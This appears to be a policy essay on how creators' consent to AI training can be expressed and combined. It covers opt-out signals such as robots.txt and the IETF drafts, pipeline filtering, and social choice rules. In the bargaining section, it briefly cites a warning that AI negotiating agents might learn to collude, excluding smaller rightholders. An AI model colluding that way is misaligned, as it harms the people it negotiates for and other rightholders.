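On the open web, a developer often can't make anyone answer, but it can choose a default that encourages the better-informed side to speak up. This idea comes from contract law, where courts usually fill gaps in a contract with the term that most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes use a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows to get a different one.

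Their best-known example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for the lost profits because it had no reason to expect them. Under that rule, a mill owner who wants full protection has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

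A developer knows what data it collects, what it plans to do with it, and which crawlers it uses, but most creators don't. If the default is not to use their work, a developer that wants it has to explain its plans and ask. An opt-out gives the developer a reason not to inform people, because anyone it informs might refuse. That may be one reason 27% of German Meta users told noyb's pollsters they hadn't heard of Meta's plan.

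A penalty default works only on people who know about it and can easily change it, which weakens this argument when it is used to defend opt-outs. A defender could say that creators know better than any developer whether they object, so perhaps the default should push them to say so. But while a developer's lawyers will know the default, most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey had never heard of the file they were supposed to use to object.

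The main drawback of a non-use default is that asking can cost more than a work is worth to the developer, who would then leave it out even if the author would have agreed. Large companies can afford to contact more people than small ones can, so the default could also strengthen their position. If a web page is anonymous and has no contact details, the developer has nobody to ask and would lose the page without learning what its author wanted.

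## How can a preference be written so that a training pipeline obeys it?

A website owner can refuse AI training with two lines of text, and most large developers' crawlers will obey them. It is much harder to write a refusal that covers a work wherever someone copies it, or an agreement whose conditions software can check. The right to refuse belongs to people and companies, but a training pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's data, handles files and web addresses, and the files often don't identify who holds that right.

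### Rules that name a crawler

The most common signal is a rule in robots.txt, a format that dates from 1994. MediaPost's *OpenAI Releases GPTBot Web Crawler That Marketers Can Block* gave the wording for OpenAI's crawler at its launch:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for every page on the site. The crawler obeys by not fetching anything.

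This rule controls collection, not use. If OpenAI gets the page from somebody else's crawl, its own crawler has still obeyed the rule. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* that Google drew the same distinction between collection and use in an October 2026 video about robots.txt.

Other developers also can't tell from the rule whether the site would refuse them too. In Lawenda's five countries, between 20% and 42% of the sites that refuse by naming crawlers name only one company's. As OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 position paper, many creators don't control the websites where their work appears, so they can't write the rule.

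### Rules that name a use

Newer signals concern what a developer does with a page after fetching it. Search engines now use AI at many stages, so a ban on "AI" would be too broad to interpret. An update from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, recommends that preferences specify the purpose of the processing, such as training a model, rather than the tools used.

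The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) takes its purpose from EU law, which calls it text and data mining. An owner can reserve that use of a page with one tag in the page's code:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The owner can also put the reservation in a file for the whole site, in the header that a server sends with each page, or inside the work's own file. TDMRep can link to a policy with licence terms, so an owner can use it to offer a licence as well as to refuse mining. The tag alone doesn't distinguish training a chatbot from other mining, such as a linguist's word counts, and very few sites use it.

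Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, separate three uses in one line of robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

This owner accepts search engines but refuses both training and "AI input", which means supplying the page to a model while it answers a question. Most Czech and Slovak opt-outs use this format but refuse only training. The format was submitted to the IETF as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which was due to expire in April 2026. A practical weakness is that crawlers need new software to read the line. Google's crawler, for example, discards any line in robots.txt it doesn't recognise.

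The IETF's own working group on AI preferences is writing two documents. One defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse, and the other sets out how to attach those preferences to content. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses:

- **AI training** means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative model. It doesn't cover models that only classify or rank things.
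- **AI use** means giving a work to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly.
- **Search** means selecting works and sending people to them, with a link to the original. It excludes AI-written summaries. Permission for search also covers training models that serve only the search application, even if the owner has refused AI training.

Their example, unusually, allows training and refuses search:

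```
train-ai=y, search=n
```

datalicenses.pages.dev's *Initiative profile* shows how the companion draft would put a refusal in the header of a web page:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Software that reads these lines assigns each use one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should do about an unknown, so the developer chooses the default. Syntax errors also produce an unknown. An owner who puts the "n" in quotation marks has expressed no preference, and a capital letter in a label invalidates the whole line. If the developer treats unknowns as permission, a typing error can allow a use that the owner meant to refuse.

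The working group has adopted both drafts, but its members have not agreed on their contents. Keller and Thomson's 2025 version of the vocabulary was meant to be sent for publication by August 2026. The September version still carries a warning that nothing in it reflects consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group is close to agreement on training and search but still divided over AI use.

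### The October 2026 proposal

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a simpler scheme that covers training alone. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, leaves the grammar of robots.txt unchanged and puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes his example:

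```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The site refuses training for everything except its press kit. As elsewhere in robots.txt, the longer matching path wins.

One rule would reach every participating company, including those whose crawlers the owner has never heard of. Crawlers already in use could read it with little change, which Cooper considers its main advantage over the working group's drafts. The rule would not stop crawlers from fetching pages. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an existing ban on all crawlers would not count as a refusal of training. Every owner who wants to refuse training this way has to add the new rule.

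Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they will support the signal, but they don't plan to treat it identically.

| Company | Start of support | Treatment of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Same as blocking Google-Extended, unless the site has its own rule for that |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Covers training; a separate setting covers use in answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Applies alongside existing rules for its crawlers |
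| Anthropic | Work under way, no date given | No details yet |

Google's interpretation matters most to site owners. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company equates the new refusal with blocking Google-Extended. That older setting covers both training and Gemini's use of web pages when it answers questions. A site whose owner refuses only training will therefore also disappear from some of Gemini's answers. The owner can reverse this only by allowing Google-Extended, which also allows training. Ordinary Google search results are unaffected.

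Microsoft separates the two uses, and its page-level settings override robots.txt. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores its older opt-out tags, NoArchive and NoCache, everywhere on that site. An owner who converts a few pages first will therefore leave the rest unprotected. OpenAI hasn't explained what it will do if the shared signal and a rule for GPTBot conflict. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises only that the company's existing controls will continue to apply.

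The proposal has no category for search or for content that a model retrieves at answer time. Cooper finds the lack of a search category striking, because Google and Microsoft account for almost the whole web search market. They could have adopted the working group's definition of search along with its definition of training. They may have decided against it partly because the search definition excludes AI-written summaries, and so would have given owners a standard way to accept links and refuse summaries.

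Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The IETF receives more than 1,000 such drafts a year, according to Cooper. Support from four such large companies could still make this one the standard in practice. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objected to the companies backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Springer also reads the draft as permitting training unless a site opts out. Strictly, a site without the new lines has expressed no preference, but the companies' own policies treat this as permission, so the effect on the site is the same.

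Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, raised a more serious problem. The four companies have not promised to avoid data from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. Unless they also check purchased and archived pages against the current signal, an owner's refusal will cover only the pages they crawl themselves. Meta has not committed to the signal.

### Signals that travel with the work

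A photograph's file can include a refusal of data mining or AI training. The IPTC's metadata standard has a field for data mining permissions, and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has designed a statement about training that forms part of a file's signed record of origin. Unlike robots.txt, both can stay with the picture when it is copied to another website.

Preferences stored in a file's metadata are often lost before the file reaches a training pipeline. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, objects that people can alter metadata, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a work. He writes for the blog of a technology industry association whose members would bear the cost of reading these signals. His objections are good reasons not to treat missing metadata as permission, but weaker reasons to ignore a refusal that is still in the file.

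A registry avoids the stripping problem by storing the preference separately from the work. Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* describes a free registry where people verify their identity and then mark their work, voice or likeness as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. AI systems are supposed to check it before using anything. People can therefore set their own preferences, whichever site hosts the copy. But the developer has to recognise the work or person first, and nothing obliges it to check the registry.

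In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video and apply the creator's choice across sources. The tool had still not appeared seven months later, and a former employee doubted that it had been a priority, according to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025).

The European Commission is trying to decide which signals AI developers should obey. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow robots.txt, as well as other protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are widely used and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. In early 2026 the Commission consulted on a list of agreed protocols, which it planned to settle in two workshops. Participants disagreed at the first, in June, and the Commission postponed the second. De Champris counts seven candidates,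 considers none fit for purpose, and complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. Until the list is settled, a photographer who relies on TDMRep or CAWG can't be sure that a signatory will read the refusal.

### From signal to training set

A developer would need to do six things to obey all these signals. The portrait of the street musician, for example, has copies on the photographer's portfolio site, a magazine's site and a social network.

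The pipeline first reads the signals for each copy and saves the site's robots.txt file, the page's header and tags, the metadata inside the image, and the date. It then translates the signals into a common form, such as allowed, disallowed or unknown for each use. Translation takes judgement, because the magazine might disallow GPTBot on its site but still allow a Swiss university.

Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from the four companies made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. Even this small share averages nearly 1,000 readings per property per day, and one reading can govern thousands of page requests. But the average could hide a crawler that rarely checks the file.

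The next step is **matching**, which links copies of the same work. Software can compare digital fingerprints of the three images, some of which survive resizing or light cropping. A refused photograph enters the training data through another site if the software misses a match, and somebody else's picture may be thrown out if it makes a false one. Matching is harder for a song that exists in several recordings or an article that other sites quote and paraphrase.

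The developer then **resolves** any conflict between the signals on the three copies and **filters** out the works it has decided to exclude. Filtering also has to cover captions, edited versions and duplicates in older collections. Synthetic data is hard to filter because if an earlier model learned from the portrait and then generated pictures for training a new model, the photographer's influence may persist in files that have nothing linking them to the original.

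After that, the developer should **record** each decision, with the signal, its source and the date, so that a photographer who asks can find out what happened. Keller and Thomson have drafted a related duty for developers that distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, though the working group may still drop it.

The last step is to **recheck** the signals before each training run. The photographer may have refused since the crawl, or the magazine may have sold a licence and removed its refusal. A pipeline that relies on the signals collected during the crawl would miss either change.

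### One photograph, three sites

Suppose the photographer has kept the copyright and the magazine has only a licence to publish. The social network gives no signal about training. In the first case below, the photographer refuses training across the portfolio site, but the magazine allows it on the page with the portrait. In the second, they swap positions.

| Rule | Photographer refuses, magazine page allows | Photographer allows, magazine page refuses |
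|---|---|---|
| Most restrictive signal wins | Exclude | Exclude |
| Most specific signal wins | Include | Exclude |
| Rightholder outranks host | Exclude | Include |
| No matching, each copy on its own | Include the magazine's copy | Include the photographer's copy |

The last row shows what happens when a pipeline checks web addresses without linking the copies. The portrait gets into the training set in both cases. Whether the social network's copy also gets in depends on what the developer does by default when no preference is stated.

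Keller and Thomson recommend the most restrictive rule unless the conflict can be settled another way. This approach is simple and protects the photographer in the first case without anyone having to prove ownership. But it also gives a veto to everyone who hosts a copy. If a reader reposts the portrait in an online shop whose software refuses AI crawlers by default, that default applies even if the photographer wanted to take part.

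Letting the most specific signal win makes sense within a single website. An owner who refuses training for the whole site but allows it for the press kit has made a deliberate exception, and both Kelley's draft and Microsoft's page-level settings follow this rule. There is little reason to apply it between websites, because having the more specific signal doesn't give the magazine authority over the photographer's copyright.

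Putting the rightholder first comes closest to EU copyright law, which lets rightholders refuse. But it requires information that most signals lack. A preference in robots.txt can be traced only to the server, and Keller and Thomson warn against assuming anything more about its origin. The magazine might be acting for itself, for the photographer, or for both.

The rules work best in sequence. A contract between the developer and the rightholder should come first, since it can settle the matter explicitly. If there is no contract, the developer should follow a preference it can trace to the rightholder. If it can't trace one, it should follow the most restrictive signal. This last rule would exclude the work of some photographers who are willing to have it used for training, but they could correct the mistake by registering.

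### Agreeing on conditions

A yes-or-no signal can't express most of what creators said in surveys they cared about, such as a price, a credit line, a time limit, or a preference for universities over companies. TDMRep policies and the Human Consent Foundation's "allowed with terms" can express these conditions, but a pipeline can obey only the conditions it can check. It can check whether the developer is a university. If the condition is payment, the pipeline has to exclude the work until somebody has paid. If the condition is that nobody uses the model to imitate the photographer, the pipeline can't check it, because the imitation would happen after training.

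In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Wiebke Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent again when someone asks a model for an output. One AI agent works out what the user wants and identifies any named song, artist or other protected reference. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, which holds each rightholder's conditions. The model generates the output only if the request meets all of them, and works that aren't in the registry can't be used. The system logs each permitted use so that the rightholder can get credit and payment.

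Their example is a request to create a song from "Rolling in the Deep" with the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original material, but not with another copyrighted work. The system would refuse the request and suggest a version she permits, such as her voice singing a song the user has written. "Rolling in the Deep" would also fail the check because nobody has registered it.

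Hutiri and colleagues argue that training is a bad time for rightholders to bargain. A song that listeners value highly may be worth hardly more than any other song as training data. Once a model has learned from a catalogue, the developer can use that model to generate synthetic data for the next one and may no longer need the originals. Checking each request, by contrast, lets rightholders charge repeatedly, change their terms or withdraw. It can also cover an artist's style and voice, which copyright often does not protect.

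This is a convincing case for a second check, particularly for voices and named artists, but much less so for using that check in place of consent to training. The registry controls requests that refer to someone identifiable, while a model draws on everything it has learned whenever it answers. A user who asks for "a breathy, high-pitched electronic vocal" may get something close to Grimes without naming her. The paper concedes that its system can't obtain consent for whole genres, and suggests steering users from generic requests towards particular artists.

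The paper lists other weaknesses. Several rightholders in one song may set incompatible conditions, someone has to own and run the registry, and users will try to trick the agents. Famous artists would probably attract most of the requests and the money. Many creators oppose generative AI no matter how precisely they can tailor their consent. The paper describes an architecture and a worked example but no test with real users, so nobody yet knows how often the agents would misread a request. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it themselves can leave out the check. Sony owns a large music business, so it has an interest in the outcome.

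### What filtering does to the model

Developers often warn that honouring refusals will make models worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training pairs of models, one on data that complied with websites' crawler opt-outs and one on data that didn't. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. With models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and opt-outs as of January 2025, the gap in general knowledge was close to zero. Leaving out the major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

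The result makes sense because thousands of websites repeat general facts, while a specialist finding may appear in only a few journals. It supports honouring opt-outs and buying licences for the fields where the developer loses most.

The study doesn't show that leaving out refused data will always do little harm to a model's performance. Its models were very small by 2026 standards, and larger models may get more out of rare documents. Its web data also came from Common Crawl, so sites that had always blocked Common Crawl's crawler were probably missing from both sides of the comparison. If the shared signal makes refusing easier in 2027, many more sites may opt out than had done so in January 2025.

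The filtering is also feasible for a much larger model, as Apertus shows. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released this open model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its team applied the robots.txt refusals in force in January 2025 to crawls from earlier years, removing those sites' pages. A conventional pipeline would have kept the 2019 articles of a newspaper that first refused in 2024. Retroactive filtering gives late refusals some effect on future models. It also answers part of Bannister's objection, since a developer can run the same check on pages that it bought or took from an archive.

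Excluding sites that block AI crawlers can change the mix of training data in ways that average test scores don't reflect. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to research by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cited by Lawenda. Differences in popularity don't fully explain the gap.

A hypothetical collection contains 1,000 reputable news sites and 100 misinformation sites, each supplying the same amount of text. If the developer drops every site that blocks any AI crawler, 400 reputable sites and about 91 misinformation sites remain, and misinformation rises from 9% of the text to nearly 19%.

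That is close to a worst case, because many of these sites block only certain crawlers, and developers can remove known misinformation sites or pay for reputable news. But those remedies cost money, so a large company can repair its news coverage more easily than a university can. A developer that honours opt-outs should therefore measure how its filter has affected each subject and type of source, as well as how much text it has removed.

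### Taking a contribution back out

All these methods act before training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, presents a model design that allows some removal of data afterwards. The model combines separate modules, called experts, each trained on a different collection of data.

The process starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner takes a copy and trains a new component, called an expert, on its own collection and its own computers, while the public part stays fixed. The owner then hands over the expert and keeps the documents. Because every expert is trained against the same fixed part, the experts can work together without the owners pooling their data. Another component, called a router, selects which experts process each piece of text. To withdraw a collection, the developer removes its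 expert, and the other experts keep working because none of them was trained on that collection.

The researchers compared models on 31 tasks. Adding the independently trained experts to the public model improved its performance by an average of 41% in relative terms. The combined model also beat earlier methods of merging separately trained models by 10.1%. It did better than a conventional model with several experts that had trained on all the data together, using the same amount of computing power, so keeping the data apart did not reduce performance in these experiments. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have, so the result may not hold at their scale.

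Removal works only for a whole expert. If 5,000 photographers contribute to one expert and one of them leaves, the developer has to retrain it or switch off the other 4,999 photographers' contributions too. Anything the public part was trained on stays in the model. People who have already downloaded the model keep the withdrawn expert, and text the model generated earlier can still influence other models. An expert can also leak some of the text it was trained on, so an owner who shares one still risks exposing confidential documents.

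Training an expert also takes a lot of data and computing power. A news agency or a scientific publisher could manage that, but a freelance photographer would have to join with others and agree on when to withdraw their shared expert.

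## Which rule should combine preferences that conflict?

Each creator should be able to refuse the use of their own work, and votes should settle only the terms that creators have to share, such as a standard fee. A plain majority vote could let 55 creators sign away the work of 45 others. But if everything is left to individual choice, one person's agreement can expose or harm people who never agreed.

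Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' votes or rankings into one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in 18th-century France, and it grew rapidly in the 20th century with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow and others. An aggregation rule takes everyone's preferences and returns one policy. For three people voting yes or no, there are 6,561 possible rules if a tie counts as a result. Theorists therefore write down conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them.

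Five rules are serious candidates for settling conflicting preferences about training data. Each creator could decide for their own work. Everyone who owns part of a work could have to agree. Creators could vote, with the result binding all of them. Creators and developers could bargain over terms. Or creators could keep a right to refuse and vote on the rest.

### One hundred creators

Suppose 100 creators have made one work each. Forty-five refuse AI training on any terms, 40 agree if the developer pays them, and 15 agree without payment. Only one in five of those who would want to change a default does so. The numbers are invented, but the 45% who refuse lies between the 9% of artists and 79% of Australian authors who refused outright in surveys.

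Under an unpaid opt-out, 17 of the 85 creators who object opt out, so the developer uses the other 83 of the 100 works, 68 of them against their creators' wishes. Under an unpaid opt-in, only 3 of the 15 willing creators opt in. The table gives the results for other rules.

| Rule | Works used | Used against the maker's wishes | Willing makers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid opt-out | 83 | 68 | 0 |
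| Paid opt-out | 91 | 36 | 0 |
| Unpaid opt-in | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Paid opt-in | 11 | 0 | 44 |
| Majority vote on unpaid use | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Majority vote on a paid licence for all works | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Paid choice that everyone answers | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The same opinions can therefore result in anywhere from none to all 100 of the works being available. An unpaid opt-in yields 3 works. Payment alone raises that to 11, and asking everyone without payment raises it to 15. Doing both raises it to 55, because most of the willing creators need to be both asked and paid.

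The paid choice that everyone answers is the only rule here that produces no mistakes in either direction. It assumes that the developer can reach all 100 people, that each work has one owner, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else. All three assumptions often fail.

### What a majority can settle

The creators reject unpaid use by 85 votes to 15 and accept the paid licence by 55 to 45. The vote on the licence also binds the 45 who voted against it, who would refuse at any price.

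The case for majority rule is better than this result suggests. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule has to work for every possible combination of votes. It has to treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). It also has to respond to changes in votes, so that if one voter switches sides in a tie, the side they join wins.

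Anonymity and neutrality are hard to accept for training data. If 100 people vote on the use of a photograph, anonymity gives the photographer's vote the same weight as that of each of the 99 strangers. Neutrality treats using a work and leaving it out the same way, although only using it is hard to undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presumption in favour of one option can justify giving up neutrality, as the presumption of innocence does for juries.

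One way to build in such a presumption is to require more than a bare majority. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people hear evidence and then decide, on behalf of a wider population, whether to accept a use of data, accept it on conditions, or reject it. An assembly would issue only recommendations that at least 75% of its members support. Among the 100 creators, the rejection of unpaid use would pass. The paid licence would fail with 55% support, but a proposal to refuse it would also fail, with 45%. The outcome would then depend on what happens when an assembly can't agree, so a default would still have to be chosen.

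Deliberation might produce larger majorities. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of similar assemblies in which three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. But those assemblies considered public policies, which don't usually require members to give up something of their own. Someone who refuses on any terms may still refuse after several days of deliberation.

The result also depends on who votes. If 100 users of the model join the 100 creators, and 90 of the users favour free training, unpaid use wins by 105 to 95. There is a reasonable case for including people other than creators. In a hypothetical example from Kyi and colleagues, a start-up wants to train on photos that people have uploaded to several platforms. The assembly that decides includes people who have never uploaded any, because they may appear in other people's photos. A separate panel of women and racialised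 people meets because AI systems have harmed those groups before. The assembly refuses, but its members are imaginary, so its refusal isn't evidence of how a real assembly would decide.

Majority rule ignores how much each person has at stake. If everyone has the same amount at stake, it leaves the fewest people disappointed. If stakes differ, weighting each person's vote by their stake does more for the group's total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. The paid licence would lose a weighted vote if each of the 45 objectors had more than about 1.22 times (55 ÷ 45) as much at stake as each of the 55 supporters. Nobody can measure stakes that precisely, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

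Majorities are more trustworthy on questions of fact. Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. A majority vote could therefore help a group judge whether a fingerprinting tool reliably finds copies of photographs, but it can't establish whether a particular photographer consents.

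### When every option loses to another

Voting gets harder with three options. Suppose the options are an opt-in, an unpaid opt-out, and a compulsory licence, under which developers can use any work for a set fee and creators can't refuse. Three equal-sized groups rank the three policies.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusers | Opt-in | Opt-out | Compulsory licence |
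| Developers | Opt-out | Compulsory licence | Opt-in |
| Payment-seekers | Compulsory licence | Opt-in | Opt-out |

All three rankings make sense. Refusers want the most control over their work, and developers want free data. Payment-seekers most want a guaranteed fee, but they would rather bargain under an opt-in than give their work away.

Refusers and payment-seekers prefer the opt-in to the opt-out, so the opt-in wins by two thirds to one third. Refusers and developers prefer the opt-out to the compulsory licence, so the opt-out wins by the same margin. But developers and payment-seekers prefer the compulsory licence to the opt-in. Every policy therefore loses to another, even though each voter's preferences are consistent. Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785.

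Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the winner. If the group first compares the opt-in with the opt-out and then puts the winner against the compulsory licence, the licence wins. If it starts with the opt-out and the licence, the opt-in wins. A developer that consults creators in stages could get any of the three results and truthfully report that a majority backed that result.

The 100 creators can produce the same cycle without any developers voting. If the 15 who share freely have the developers' ranking, the opt-in beats the opt-out by 85 to 15, the opt-out beats the licence by 60 to 40, and the licence beats the opt-in by 55 to 45. But the cycle would disappear if those 15 people ranked the opt-in second instead of third, because the opt-in would then beat both alternatives.

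Arrow's theorem shows that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He set five conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
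- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Comparing options in pairs by majority vote meets all but the one that excludes cycles. To break a cycle, a rule has to draw on other information or give some people more power than others.

The Borda count, for example, uses each option's place in the whole ranking. If creators give three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, the opt-in gets 230 points from the 100 creators, the compulsory licence 195 and the opt-out 175. The count always produces a ranking, but it breaks Arrow's fourth condition, which encourages tactical voting. The 55 creators who prefer the licence to the opt-in could all claim to rank the licence first, the opt-out second and the opt-in third. The licence would then win with 210 points, against 200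 for the opt-out and 190 for the opt-in. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that with three or more possible winners, any rule that always picks a single winner allows such tactics, unless it lets one person decide the result or restricts how people may rank the options.

Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, and only to rules that use rankings without comparing how much people gain or lose. It shows that cycles can occur but not how often, and even small departures from completely random preferences can make them much rarer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that group decisions are meaningless, as people sometimes think, or that populist democracy is impossible, as the political scientist William Riker concluded from it. Nor does it entitle a developer to ignore creators just because their wishes can't be combined perfectly.

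The economist Duncan Black proved that cycles can't occur if everyone ranks the options by their distance from a favourite point on a single line. The three policies form a line, from the one that gives creators the most control to the one that gives them the least. But the payment-seekers don't meet Black's condition, because they care about money as well as control and so rank both ends above the middle.

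If the opt-out also paid a fee, payment-seekers might prefer it to the opt-in. If they did, it would beat the opt-in by 55 to 45 and the compulsory licence by 60 to 40. Voting is good at finding this sort of compromise, but even after winning both votes, the paid opt-out would use 36 works against their makers' wishes, overriding about a third of the voters.

### Works with several owners

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* points out that a single music track can involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a sample from someone else's recording. Some of these contributors hold separate legal rights in the track, and they may disagree about whether it should be used to train AI.

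Requiring unanimity protects every owner, but it quickly reduces the supply of works as the number of owners per work grows. If each of five owners independently agrees with probability 0.8, all five agree with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten owners, the probability is about 11%. Owners who work together probably have similar views, which would raise these figures, but never above 80%.

Inaction by owners changes the result far more. Suppose only one in five owners acts on their wishes. If all five owners of a song must opt in, about one song in 10,000 can be used for training. If any one owner can opt the song out, 82% of songs stay in use, although all five owners accept training for only 33%.

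If three of the five owners could decide for all of them, the share would rise to 94%. P2P Foundation's *Collective Consent* suggests that the choice between majority and unanimity will depend on factors such as the size of the group and the sensitivity of the data. For songs, it seems sensible to apply different rules to different parts of the work. The owners could decide by majority about a melody they wrote together, while the singer keeps a veto over the use of her voice.

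Unanimity also gives a lot of bargaining power to the last owner to sign. If four owners have accepted $100 each and the developer would pay up to $1,000 for the song, the fifth can hold out for nearly $600 even if they have no objection to training.

Some works, such as folk songs and traditional music, have no clear owners. The communities that cherish them may not regard them as anyone's individual property, and often can't trace them to a particular creator. Asking every owner for permission makes little sense for such works, so a developer would have to deal with the community in some other way.

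### Bargaining over terms

Bargaining lets people trade conditions that a vote would force into a single package. A historian might charge nothing but insist on credit, while an illustrator might want a high fee and a two-year limit. People can sometimes reach agreement quickly. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants agreed on privacy settings for connected devices in 97.5% of the scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average.

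Training data is a harder case. The 45 refusers would not accept any price, so no deal with them is possible. For the 40 who want payment, the cost of negotiating can exceed the value of the deal. If a photograph is worth $5 to a developer and the photographer would accept $2, both would gain from a sale, but not if arranging it takes $20 of somebody's time.

AI agents that negotiate for each side could lower the cost of negotiating. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that such agents might also coordinate in ways that exclude smaller rightholders or entrench dominant companies. They could learn to collude because collusion is profitable, even if their developers never intended it. Collective licensing can spread the cost of negotiating, but it raises the question of who may sign on behalf of which rightholders.

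Creators would not have equal bargaining power even if negotiating took little time and money. A developer can usually do without any one photograph, so an individual photographer can't credibly demand much for it.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began from the common objection that majority voting is illiberal. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most of the community wants you on your back. He then showed that giving people even a little control over such matters can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares.

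His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man decides whether he reads the book, Prude doesn't and Lewd does. But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. The group should therefore prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading because both men do, Lewd reading to nobody reading because that is Lewd's decision, and nobody reading to Prude reading because that is Prude's decision. These preferences form a cycle without any majority vote. The cycle comes from a conflict between individual rights and the principle, associated with the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that a group should follow a unanimous preference.

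The same thing could happen with training data only if creators had unusual views about one another's work. A novelist might oppose AI training but prefer giving up her own book to letting a rival's lurid thriller influence the models. The rival might be happy for developers to use his thriller but find it funnier if they used only her book. If each decides about their own book, the developer trains on the thriller, although both authors would prefer it to train on her novel.

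Real objectors are unlikely to offer their own work to keep someone else's out. In the 100-creator example, everyone's preferences concern only their own work, so the paradox can't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes assuming that people's preferences are not "meddlesome" as a standard way to avoid the paradox. It also notes that several critics reject Sen's way of modelling rights. A right to refuse can mean control over what happens to your own book, without implying how society should rank every possible outcome.

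The paradox is a weak argument against a right to refuse, because the novelist could still waive her right and the two authors could make a deal. A much more common conflict between individual choice and everyone's wishes arises because training on one person's work can harm someone else.

### When one person's yes affects others

Suppose a developer offers two composers $1,000 each to train on their music. Each catalogue the model trains on makes it a better competitor and costs each composer $600 in lost commissions. Whatever the other does, a composer gains $400 by accepting rather than refusing. So both accept, and both end up $200 worse off than if neither had. Each gave real consent to the use of their own music, but both would have voted against training on the two catalogues.

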